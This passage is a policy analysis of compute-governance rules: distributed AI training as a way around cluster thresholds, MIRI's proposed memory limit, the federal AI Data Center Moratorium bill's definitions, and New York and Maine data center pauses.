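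Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute across separate sites than pretraining, because most of the work is running the model to generate answers. More than 800 contributors did this for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, and a separate set of machines used the answers to update the model. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but it is unclear whether decentralized training was the cause.

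In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI concludes from a simulation that distributed training could produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold, using hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. He warns that the simulation extrapolates mainly from experiments with up to 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of groups. He considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP.

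Rahman also says that the extra cost makes this kind of training unattractive today. A developer would use it only if avoiding a rule were worth that cost. Existing laws mostly require reports and safety plans, and complying with them is probably much cheaper than avoiding them this way. A ban on training would give developers a far stronger reason to use it.

### One training run on several clouds

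Splitting a training run across several cloud companies used to be very inefficient because the copies of the model had to exchange updates at every step. The Chinese company in the earlier example, which rented 700 H100s from each of ten operators, would have had trouble training a single model this way. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods make splitting a run significantly more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

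Suppose a law requires cloud companies to report any customer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in a year, and a customer spreads 1.2 × 10^25 evenly over four companies. Each company records only 3 × 10^24, so none has to report the customer. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which companies would set warnings at fractions of the threshold, measuring use in chip-hours without looking at the customer's data or code. With a warning at a quarter of the threshold, or 2.5 × 10^24, all four companies would notice the customer. But someone would still have to compare their warnings to discover that the customer's total exceeded 10^25.

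Sharing this information has a drawback, because cloud companies are competitors and a customer's computing use can reveal its plans. A government office could instead receive the warnings in confidence and combine them, much as tax authorities add up a person's income from several employers. The office would need a reliable way to identify customers and their affiliates. Ansari rates identity checks as possible in the near term and finds coordination between companies harder.

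Automatic classification of workloads is a weaker answer. In one set of tests, software recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari notes that the tests took place in cooperative settings and that accuracy falls when customers split training across several companies. Even with a perfect classifier, each company would learn only that a customer was training something, which is legal.

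### Why MIRI added a memory limit

The original definitions, in MIRI's *Article II*, measure chips by speed alone, so two chips with the same amount of memory can count very differently.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory per chip | Memory allowed by a limit of 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion | 80 GB | about 4,000 GB |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 trillion | 80 GB | 1,280 GB |

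The older A100 does arithmetic at less than a third of the H100's speed, so an owner of A100s could have about three times as much memory as an owner of H100s without registering a cluster. A group of chips with slow links to other groups usually has to hold a complete copy of the model, so more memory allows a bigger model. Each additional operation improves a model much less if the model is too small for its training compute.

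In April 2026, MIRI proposed amending the definition so that chips would form a covered cluster if their combined speed or memory exceeded that of 16 H100s. The amendment sets the memory limit at 16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB and leaves the three tests of place, bandwidth and shared work unchanged. Owners therefore couldn't avoid coverage by choosing slow chips with a lot of memory.

According to Rahman, the amendment cuts the largest model that an unregistered group can hold from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. To build a more capable model, a developer has to either train a small model for an inefficiently long time or divide one copy of a model among several groups. The groups then have to exchange intermediate results over slow links, which reduces quality and slows training.

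The second option is technically possible. *Agora* (2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters split across different participants' machines. Because the participants communicated over the internet, the developers had to compress both the updates and the intermediate results. The model is less than a tenth of the largest size that would fit under the memory limit, so it provides little evidence about the cost at larger sizes.

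### How much the memory limit helps

MIRI's announcement estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The estimates may differ partly because the models differ in size. Both figures appear to come from the same simulator, so they aren't independent estimates.

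The announcement says that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole." Rahman's paper says more cautiously that it makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible. The paper's description is more accurate, because a government or a very large company could afford a cost increase of 50–100%. Both sources also estimate that a developer would need about five times as many groups. This probably matters more than the added cost, because every additional site needs premises, equipment and people, any of which could draw attention to the project.

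Rahman thinks the memory limit places little burden on other owners, because research workstations and servers with 640 GB of memory remain below it. But a university with three of these servers in one building would have 1,920 GB and need to register. If each server held eight A100s, the three together would be slower than eight H100s, so the university would not have had to register under the original definition. The limit is most likely to affect institutions that keep older equipment.

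The amendment may also cover more than its drafters intended. The announcement and Rahman's paper both refer to high-bandwidth memory, but the new definition uses the term "accelerator memory," which could include the slower memory in graphics cards. A film studio with 54 cards of 24 GB each would have 1,296 GB. It would have no covered cluster if only high-bandwidth memory counts, but it might have one if graphics card memory also counts and the treaty's unwritten annex treats the cards as AI chips. Replacing "accelerator memory" with "high-bandwidth memory" would remove the ambiguity, but it would also exempt any number of graphics cards from the memory limit.

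### Registries, rewards and inspections

The other remedies are meant to find chips or people rather than redefine a cluster. Rahman uses his own judgment to rate how well each would work and how much it would burden everyone else.

| Remedy | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
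| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Distributed training wastes some computing power, so it needs more chips than training on a single cluster. This is why a registry of chips and their owners works well against it. If officials can account for most chips, a large secret run becomes difficult however its organizers arrange the hardware.

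Its main weakness is the stock of chips already sold, which Decoupled DiLoCo has made more useful. A registry that began with new chips would leave these out. Other countries would also have to trust each government's records. MIRI's *Article V*, a commentary on bringing chips into monitored facilities, expects large data centers to be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. For smaller ones, it relies on each country's own process, with international oversight to build confidence.

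Verifying where chips are would make the records more reliable. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. MIRI says manufacturers could design chips with this capability or add hardware to existing ones. Rahman is less optimistic about existing chips, many of which lack the necessary built-in software.

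Whistleblower rewards need no new technology. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which protects people who report financial violations from retaliation and pays them 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would apply the idea to chip smuggling. Rahman would extend it to illegal training runs.

A reward paid as a share of penalties is limited by the size of those penalties. California's law caps them at $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, which might not persuade an engineer to risk a well-paid career. A treaty would need larger fines or a separate reward fund. Rewards also do little against a government's own project, because people working on it may have no safe way to report it and no access to a foreign reward program.

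Inspections could begin almost immediately, according to MIRI, because inspectors can count chips and install cameras with current technology. The countries involved would have to agree to give them access. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia conducted at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Those inspections covered declared sites with large, distinctive weapons, whereas inspectors of small computing sites would first need information from the registry or an informant about which buildings to visit.

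If inspectors find one site, closing it may not stop the training. Decoupled DiLoCo was designed to continue when a group fails, so it could also continue after a police raid on one site. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across all the suspected sites.

### Chips limited to a fixed set of partners

Chipmakers could also build the definition of a cluster into the hardware. A "fixed set" design, like the lists of permitted connections in Aguirre's proposal, lets a chip communicate at high speed only with an approved group of chips.

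Rahman says this would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on. That seems doubtful if the restriction covers only fast connections, since DiLoCo is designed to work without them. To stop low-communication training, the design would also have to restrict slow traffic between groups. But a chip has to receive data and return results to do legitimate work, and a rule that separated this traffic from training traffic would again depend on knowing what the data was for.

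Current chips don't have this feature. Ansari cites an estimate that the hardware controls a treaty would need most would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them in 2032 at the earliest. Until then, fixed sets would do nothing about the chips people already own.

Strict limits on communication would also block useful projects. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training can use private data without moving it to a central organization. For example, several hospitals could train a diagnostic model together while each kept its patients' records on its own machines. This is technically the same kind of arrangement that MIRI wants to catch. An authority could approve the hospitals as one set, but it would have to know who they were, what they were training and how much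 compute they intended to use.

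## The federal data center moratorium bill: connected sites under common control

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States. Inspectors wouldn't need to count operations or watch network traffic, because construction is easy to see, whereas a training run spread over many small sites is hard to find. They would need to know which buildings make up one data center, so the bill combines a test of location with a test of common control.

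### What the bill would do and where it stands

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. It opens with warnings about job losses and human extinction, many of them from the heads of AI companies. The moratorium would start the day the bill became law. Construction could not "commence or proceed," so builders would also have to stop projects already under way. They could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, that the federal government approve AI products before release, that workers share in the gains and that communities be able to reject a data center nearby. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

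The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines and doesn't direct any agency to fill in its definitions.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the companion bill, H.R. 9442, on June 24. The text she posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same definition, moratorium and export clause as the Senate bill, so a court would face the same questions under either bill.

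By the end of August, the House bill had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A page of the same name from PolicySoup (2026), another bill tracker, listed no hearings or amendments for the Senate bill that month. On November 17, supporters were still urging Congress to pass the measure, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). So both bills appear to still be in committee in December 2026. Like the Remote Access Security Act, they will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

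Prospects for a federal moratorium have improved, though not enough to make passage likely. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported in July that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, had endorsed a federal pause, while Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, had avoided backing it. Democrats then won both chambers in November. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called for a moratorium the same month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

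President Trump wants more data centers and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats in the new Congress, so even a united party would need Republican help.

### Two ways to qualify as an AI data center

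Under section 3(a) of the bill, an AI data center consists of buildings and stationary equipment that meet both of these conditions:

- Place: they stand on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites."
- Ownership: one entity, or entities under common control, own or operate them.

They must also meet at least one of these:

- Use: someone uses them to develop or operate AI models "at scale."
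- Power and equipment: their rated capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts (MW), and they either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts (kW) to a single server rack or have liquid cooling.

As a formula:

AI data center = place AND ownership AND (AI use at scale OR (over 20 MW AND (20 kW racks OR liquid cooling)))

The moratorium covers some data centers below 20 MW and excludes some above it. A 10 MW site qualifies if it trains AI models at scale. A 50 MW site with air cooling and low-power racks doesn't qualify if it only runs payroll software. A different bill, which the Senate passed by 62 votes to 33, uses 20 MW as its only threshold. It would make data centers above that size pay more toward the electricity grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

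By Epoch AI's power figures, 20 MW can power and cool about 100 racks of Nvidia GB200 chips, equivalent to roughly 18,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in a little over five months. Sites below the power limit can therefore do large training runs, and the bill covers them only through the use test.

A site meets the power part of the power-and-equipment test if either its rated capacity or its actual peak load exceeds 20 MW, so an owner can't avoid the limit by running a 30 MW building at half power. The equipment part applies to sites "designed or equipped" for powerful racks, which includes a building wired for them, even if its owner has so far installed only low-power racks. On a literal reading, a single 20 kW rack in a large hall is enough to meet the equipment part.

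The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence data center" doesn't require any AI. A liquid-cooled 25 MW supercomputer that models the climate meets the definition, and its owner couldn't upgrade it during the moratorium.

### "At scale" without a number

The use test depends on the phrase "at scale," which the bill does not define. Scale could refer to at least three things: the size of the model, the number of people it serves or the size of the computer it runs on. A university that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 chips has a large model and a small computer. A hospital chain may run a tiny model on millions of scans. A cloud company may rent 10,000 chips to thousands of customers, none of whom runs a large workload.

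The bill's findings are mostly about the biggest companies and superintelligence, which suggests a high threshold for "at scale". The rest of the definition is less helpful, because a judge could read "at scale" as starting at 20 MW or at a few dozen chips without making any part of the definition redundant. If it started at 20 MW, the use test would still add large air-cooled sites. If it started at a few dozen chips, the power test would still add supercomputers that run no AI.

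Leaving out the number makes the limit harder to design around. Nvidia could design the H20 to fit a published export limit, but nobody can design a building to fall just below "at scale." The standard can also rise or fall as algorithms improve, without a new law. The disadvantage is uncertainty, mainly for owners of mid-sized sites. The largest companies know they are covered and hobbyists know they aren't, but the owner of a 3 MW site and its bank can't be sure.

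The use test is also written in the present tense, covering buildings that "are used" for AI. A developer could therefore argue that a planned hall doesn't meet the test until it opens, after construction has finished. A court would probably reject this argument and look at the intended use, since the bill expressly covers new data centers. But intended use is harder to prove than what the blueprints show, and a company could describe its hall as general cloud computing. The power-and-equipment test can be applied to the blueprints, so it matters most before a site opens.

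The moratorium also applies to construction and upgrading, not to use. The owner of an existing 50 MW hall can therefore switch its chips from video processing to AI without breaking the rule. Replacing the hall's H100s with GB200 chips, which each do about two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic, is probably an upgrade even if the building itself doesn't change, because the bill lists server racks among the parts of a data center. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is probably just a repair. The bill doesn't define "upgrading," so the cases in between are unclear.

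### Words from a chemical-reporting law

Much of the bill's definition closely matches the definition of "facility" in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires companies to tell officials what hazardous chemicals they store and release. The Act's definition appears in the U.S. Code under the title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

| Part | Right-to-know act | Moratorium bill |
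|---|---|---|
| Things | "all buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items" | The same, "such as server racks" |
| Place | "a single site or on contiguous or adjacent sites" | "a single site or on contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" |
| Owner | "the same person" | "the same entity" |
| Control | "under common control with, such person" | "under the common control of that entity" |
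| Occupants | Not mentioned | Single-occupant and multi-occupant sites both count |
| Size or use | None in this definition | AI at scale, or power and equipment |

Borrowing wording from an older law usually makes a new one more predictable, because courts can look at how earlier courts interpreted it. The drafters weakened that advantage by adding "or otherwise connected" to the most important part of the wording. Counting sites together also has heavier consequences under the bill, where it can lead to a ban, than under the chemical law, where it means more paperwork.

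The new phrase could refer to several kinds of link between two sites with the same owner:

| Link | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A private fiber line joins the sites | The internet connects almost all data centers |
| Electricity | One private power plant supplies both | The public grid connects most sites in a region |
| Pipe | The sites share cooling water or a gas line | This has little to do with computing |
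| Shared work | The sites train one model together | The work can change overnight |

If any link were enough, a cloud company's sites across the country would be one data center. Every 2 MW site it owned would then belong to a facility far above 20 MW, and one powerful rack anywhere could satisfy the equipment part for all of them. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this, although *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, refers only to "connected facilities."

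Courts could read "otherwise connected" narrowly or broadly. They tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. "Contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe land, so "otherwise connected" might mean something similar, such as two plots joined by a private road. But courts also try to give every word some effect, and the phrase adds very little if it only covers sites that are practically neighbors.

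A sensible middle reading would cover links that an owner builds or leases to join its sites, such as dedicated fiber, a private power line or a pipe, but not the public internet or the grid. It would miss some work shared between sites, such as DiLoCo training over ordinary internet connections. To cover that work, a court would have to find that a joint training run "connects" the sites, which stretches the word's meaning.

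### Summit Petroleum and the meaning of "adjacent"

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once tried to achieve a similar result by relying only on the word "adjacent" in its air-pollution rules. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the agency in an oil and gas case, *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012).

Summit owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas. The gas came from about 100 wells spread over 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant. Summit owned the wells and the underground pipelines that connected them to the plant, but not the land in between. The plant emitted slightly less than the 100 tons of relevant pollutants a year that would have made it a major source. Adding the sulfur dioxide from any one well would have put it over that limit.

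The company and state officials asked the EPA in January 2005 whether to count the wells. While they waited, the agency issued a 2007 memo telling officials to concentrate on distance for oil and gas sites, then withdrew it with another memo in 2009. The withdrawal let the agency rely on functional relationships again, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Aggregation of Emissions Units for Purposes of Defining "Major" Sources*. The EPA then decided that the plant and wells were one source because they worked together to make a single product.

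In August 2012, two of the three judges rejected this. They held that "adjacent" plainly means physically near, so they did not have to defer to the agency. The majority wrote that the EPA's reading "undermines the plain meaning of the text" (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, *Sixth Circuit Vacates EPA's Determination Over Agency's Interpretation of "Adjacent"*). They sent the case back for the agency to decide whether the sites were close enough to be adjacent. Bumpers and Williams (2013), in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on EPA Oil and Gas Source Aggregation*, expected the decision to affect the industry's permits significantly.

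The EPA first tried to limit the ruling to the four states in that court's territory. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down this policy in 2014 because the agency's own rules required it to treat regions alike. In 2016 the EPA wrote a new rule for oil and gas production. Two sites now count as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment, such as storage tanks. In 2019 the EPA issued guidance that returned to judging adjacency by distance alone for most other industries.

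The 2016 rule limits a functional test by distance, which makes it much easier to apply than either of the old approaches. It might not have helped Summit, because if the plant had shared equipment with the well 500 feet away, the two would have been counted together and exceeded 100 tons.

Summit would probably have lost under the moratorium bill's wording. Its pipelines physically connected sites up to eight miles apart, much as a private fiber line connects two data halls. The ruling concerned rules that contained only the words "contiguous" and "adjacent," so an owner with two linked halls couldn't rely on it to exclude other kinds of connection. The owner could still cite the case to argue that running one workload at two sites is a functional relationship rather than a connection between places.

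More than seven years passed between Summit's question and the court's ruling, which only returned the matter to the agency. A company can build several data centers in that time. If a judge let construction continue during the lawsuit, the owner of two linked halls might finish both before losing. If the judge stopped construction, the owner might lose years on a project that turned out to be legal. Naming the links that count, or adding a distance as the EPA did, would reduce both risks.

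### Who controls a data center

Nobody disputed control in the Summit case, because one company owned everything. In a data center, several parties can have a claim to control. An investment fund may own the building, a cloud company may own the chips, and an AI developer may rent both for ten years. The bill covers whoever "owned or operated" the buildings or equipment, which allows for the racks inside a hall having a different owner from the hall. It also requires the Secretary of Energy to report quarterly on every data center's "financial vehicles," which would help officials trace ownership through layers of companies.

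The bill doesn't define control. Majority ownership is the easy case, but two partners may each own half, or a customer with no shares may make the important decisions. For decades, the EPA judged control in air-pollution cases by many factors, including how much neighboring businesses depended on each other. In 2018, it narrowed the test to the power to dictate decisions that affect whether pollution rules apply to a source or whether the source complies with them. It did so in a letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a separate company that planned to process the landfill's gas. The two businesses depended on each other, but neither had that power over the other, so the EPA advised treating them separately.

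Control under the bill could mean the power to decide whether a company builds or upgrades a site. A customer that only rents most of a hall's capacity doesn't have this power. An AI developer that orders a hall, specifies its design and can insist on new chips every two years comes much closer, even if it owns no part of the building. This definition fits the purpose of a construction ban, but officials would have to read confidential contracts to apply it.

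The control clause also seems to contain a drafting slip. The chemical law covers companies under common control *with* each other, meaning that they have the same owner. The bill has "under the common control *of* that entity," which, read literally, repeats the case of a company that the entity controls. Suppose one woman owns two companies that each build a 15 MW hall on the same street. Neither company controls the other, and it is doubtful that she is an "entity," whereas the chemical law expressly includes individuals among its "persons." If a holding company owned both builders, a court could treat the holding company as the entity and count both halls. A court would probably include the woman's companies too, because "common" otherwise adds nothing, but replacing "of" with "with" would settle the matter.

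### Four sites under the definition

The first three cases below involve liquid-cooled halls of 15 MW each. Each hall could hold about 76 racks of GB200 chips, or about 13,700 H100-equivalents.

| Case | Covered by power and equipment? | Covered if used for AI at scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Two halls side by side, one owner | Yes: 30 MW together | Yes |
| Two halls 50 km apart on one private fiber, one owner | Only if the fiber makes them "connected" | Yes, separately or together |
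| Two halls side by side, unrelated owners, one AI developer as customer | Only if the developer owns or operates equipment in both | Yes, separately or together |
| One 30 MW site with air cooling and racks below 20 kW | No | Yes |

The adjacent halls are the simplest case. The owner can't avoid having them counted together by putting each in a separate subsidiary. Leaving a strip of someone else's land between them wouldn't work either, because the halls would still be adjacent, though no longer contiguous.

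A signal crosses 50 km of fiber in about a quarter of a millisecond, so the two halls could easily train one model together. Their legal status depends on whether the fiber makes them "otherwise connected." If it does, they form a 30 MW data center. If not, each hall is below 20 MW, and officials would have to show that the owner intends to run AI at scale. The owner could also delay the decision until after the halls are built by leasing the fiber later, though adding it might then count as an upgrade.

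When the two buildings have unrelated owners, the result depends on their contracts with the AI developer. If the developer installs its own racks in both buildings, one entity owns the equipment, and the equipment's total power may exceed 20 MW. If the developer only rents computing time, each owner owns and operates its own hall, and the halls are separate unless the developer has enough influence to control both. The same chips could do the same work under either contract, so developers have a reason to rent. Any test based on ownership has this weakness when the sites are connected through a shared customer.

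An engineer could design the air-cooled site to avoid the equipment part. Twenty thousand H100s need about 25 MW before cooling, or roughly 10 kW for each server of eight. If the owner puts one server in each of 2,500 racks and cools them with air, no rack reaches 20 kW. The wiring must also be unable to deliver 20 kW to any rack, because the test covers the capacity the building was designed for. This design needs more floor space and longer cables, and it rules out racks like the GB200's, which need liquid cooling and far more power.

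In all four cases, the use test can cover a site that the other test misses, as long as a court considers 15 MW of AI chips to be "at scale," which seems likely. Dividing the halls or weakening the racks therefore helps only an owner that can also deny or hide the AI work. This makes the bill harder to avoid than the 2023 executive order, whose cluster definition had no alternative test based on use.

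### Building abroad

A company barred from building a data center in Ohio could build one in Ontario instead. The moratorium would probably not apply there, because American courts normally presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly intends otherwise. The moratorium could also expand the data center industry abroad, since an American AI developer can rent computing power in Canada as easily as at home.

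Section 4 of the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium. *Section by Section* states that the aim is to promote global coordination on AI safety. A country that passed comparable laws could receive the hardware even while construction in the United States was still halted.

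Unlike the existing chip rules, the ban has no performance threshold. It covers semiconductors and every product that contains them, including network equipment and storage, if the buyer wants them for one of the forbidden uses. The summary refers to "advanced AI chips," but the bill's text has no such restriction, so a weaker product like the H20 would not be exempt.

The ban would also override the licenses the Commerce Department grants under those rules. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped.

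Few countries, if any, would qualify at first. The laws the bill describes include approval of AI products before release, local vetoes over data centers and a ban on subsidies. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't make providers wait for government approval. One condition even requires companies to share their wealth with "the people of the United States," which no foreign parliament is likely to enact. A court would presumably accept a foreign equivalent, but the bill doesn't specify how close the match must be or who decides.

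If almost no country qualified, American chipmakers could hardly sell chips for new AI data centers at home or abroad. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek, calls a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" even without mentioning exports. Supporters could answer that this severity gives other governments a reason to act, but it does so only while buyers have no good alternative to American chips. Huawei's limited supply of parts made American chips valuable in 2025, but a worldwide export ban would give every other country a strong reason to help American chipmakers' competitors grow.

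The ban would not remove chips already abroad. Their owners could keep renting them to anyone, including American developers, although the ban also covers "in-country transfers," which might include a change of use or user within a foreign country. This would be hard to police. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, for suspected chip smuggling, and the department put it on a trade blacklist only in November 2026.

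The export clause restricts existing data centers abroad more tightly than the moratorium restricts existing ones in the United States. An American owner could presumably still replace a failed chip, because a repair isn't an upgrade, but a Canadian owner couldn't buy the replacement from the United States, because the export ban applies to hardware for any AI data center, old or new.

The export ban also lacks its own definition of an AI data center. The bill's definition applies only "in this section," meaning section 3, and the export ban is in section 4. The sponsors surely meant the term to have the same meaning in both sections, but as written, the tests of place, ownership and power do not apply to exports. An exporter would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "artificial intelligence data center" and, again, of "at scale."

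## State data center pauses set in megawatts

The federal moratorium bill uses electrical power as one of several tests. Three state measures from 2026 define temporary data center pauses mainly by a megawatt threshold. Maine's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has not signed the bill her legislature passed. Only the executive order Hochul issued in July is in force as of December 2026.

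All three measures are meant to protect electricity grids, water supplies and household bills. They limit AI computing only as a side effect, and they apply to data centers whether or not they run AI. Hochul's order covers a 60 MW site that only stores files for customers, but it exempts Empire AI, a New York research consortium.

### Maine's bill and the veto

The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, the version of the bill that went forward, would have barred towns and state agencies until November 1, 2027, from accepting applications or issuing permits for the "development, construction or operation" of a data center with a load of 20 MW or more. Maine House Democrats described the amended bill in nearly the same words.

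The ban covered old buildings as well as new ones, because the definition of a data center included "a facility within a larger structure" and the ban extended to operating permits. A company that wanted to put 25 MW of servers in a disused factory would have had to wait if it needed any state or local permit.

The text had no rule for adding buildings together. Suppose a company plans two 15 MW halls on neighboring plots. If each hall counts as a separate facility, neither reaches 20 MW, and the company can apply for both on the same day. An official could argue that the halls are one facility, but would find little support in the text. The pause would apply more clearly if the company enlarged a single hall from 15 to 30 MW, because it would be seeking approval for a 30 MW data center.

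A rival version, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have counted the two halls as 30 MW because it measured the combined load "at a single site or contiguous parcels under common ownership or control." It also would have let the state's Public Utilities Commission exempt projects that met certain conditions, such as not materially raising other customers' costs. An exempt data center would have needed the commission's approval to later use more power than its owner had declared, including when it grew in phases.

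According to IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects*, the bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said legislators considered exemptions and chose the version without them. That version also left out the rule for adding sites together.

Neither version specifies whether power from a company's own generators counts. The rival text has a separate 100 MW limit on electricity delivered by a utility, which suggests its general measure included power from any source. In the version that passed, "load" most naturally means everything the equipment draws, but a company with its own power plant could have argued that only its load on the grid counted.

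Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the legislature passed the bill on April 14, 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In her veto message (Maine Governor's Office, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million data center in Jay. She would have signed it with that exception. The veto evidently stood, because Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described New York in July as the first state to impose a statewide moratorium.

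Part of Mills's argument was that the Jay project would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent because its developers planned to reuse the buildings, water supply and electrical equipment of a paper mill that had closed in 2023. Reuse can save the cost of new power lines, but it doesn't reduce the electricity the servers draw. The rival version's exemption fits her argument better than a general exception for old buildings would, because it depended on whether power was available without upgrades charged to other customers.

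### New York's bill

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing new permits to large data centers for one year. The bill defines a large data center as one with a peak demand of at least 20 MW, counting all facilities "under common ownership or control at the same site." The legislature passed it on June 4, according to *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mintz.

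Two 15 MW halls that one company builds on the same plot count as 30 MW, but if the company builds them on neighboring plots, it can argue that they are two sites, since the bill doesn't define a site. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have prevented this argument by covering "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites," almost the same phrase as in the federal bill. The earlier bill would also have applied to local permits and lasted more than three years.

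The bill that passed is weak on expansion. The pause does not apply to the "modification" of a permit that the department has already issued, so the owner of a 15 MW data center could ask to modify its permit to add another 15 MW. The department might require a new permit for doubling a data center, but the bill doesn't specify how large a modification can be. Large data centers that have started construction by the day the bill takes effect are also exempt.

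A later part of the New York State Senate version of the bill requires an existing large data center to pay for local benefits if it has a major expansion of 20 MW or more. The bill has no rule for adding up successive expansions, so an owner could structure them over time to stay under the threshold, adding 19 MW, waiting, and then adding another 19 MW.

The bill applies to sites that receive electricity, gas or water from a utility, so generating power on site would not usually exempt a data center. A company that burns piped gas to make its own electricity is still a gas customer. Only a site with no utility service at all might fall outside the bill. It is less clear whether "peak demand" includes power generated on site. A data center with 30 MW of equipment and 12 MW of its own generation may take only 18 MW from the grid, but the bill refers to demand "used for" computing, which favors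 counting all 30 MW.

### Hochul's executive order

Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14 without signing or vetoing the bill. *New York State E.O. 62*, a summary by ISOC LIVE, says the order defines a data center as a facility or group of facilities on the same or contiguous sites that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more. As under the federal bill, running a larger facility at half power doesn't avoid the limit. The limit applies regardless of the electricity's source.

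The definition doesn't mention ownership. On a literal reading, two 30 MW halls on adjoining plots count as one 60 MW data center even if unrelated companies own them, though "group of facilities" may imply some closer relationship. A single company with the same two halls could stay below the limit by leaving a strip of someone else's land between them, which wouldn't work under the federal bill.

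The order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to hold applications for discretionary construction or expansion permits unless it had found them complete before July 14. Axios reported that the pause would last up to one year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed end date. The pause continues until another department finishes a study of the industry's environmental effects.

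| | Maine bill (vetoed) | New York bill (unsigned) | New York order (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 20 MW load | 20 MW peak demand | 50 MW actual or possible use |
| Phases on one site | No rule for separate buildings | Added together if under common control | Added together |
| Neighboring sites | No rule | Probably separate | Added together if contiguous |
| Common ownership | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
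| Expansion | Probably covered if the facility reaches 20 MW | May be exempt as a permit modification | Covered |
| Existing buildings | Covered | Covered if a new state environmental permit is needed | Covered if a discretionary state permit is needed |
| On-site generation | Unclear, probably counts | Probably counts | Counts |

None of the three texts makes clear whether a company must count later phases that it has planned but not yet applied to build.

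A developer in New York can also avoid the order without making its project smaller. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that a project above 50 MW may go ahead if it needs only local approvals. The paused permits include those for wetlands, air, water and stormwater, so a developer could avoid needing some of them by choosing a site without wetlands or a cooling system that uses less water. This probably won't help many large projects, because big banks of diesel backup generators tend to need air permits. An on-site gas power plant would make a state permit harder to avoid.

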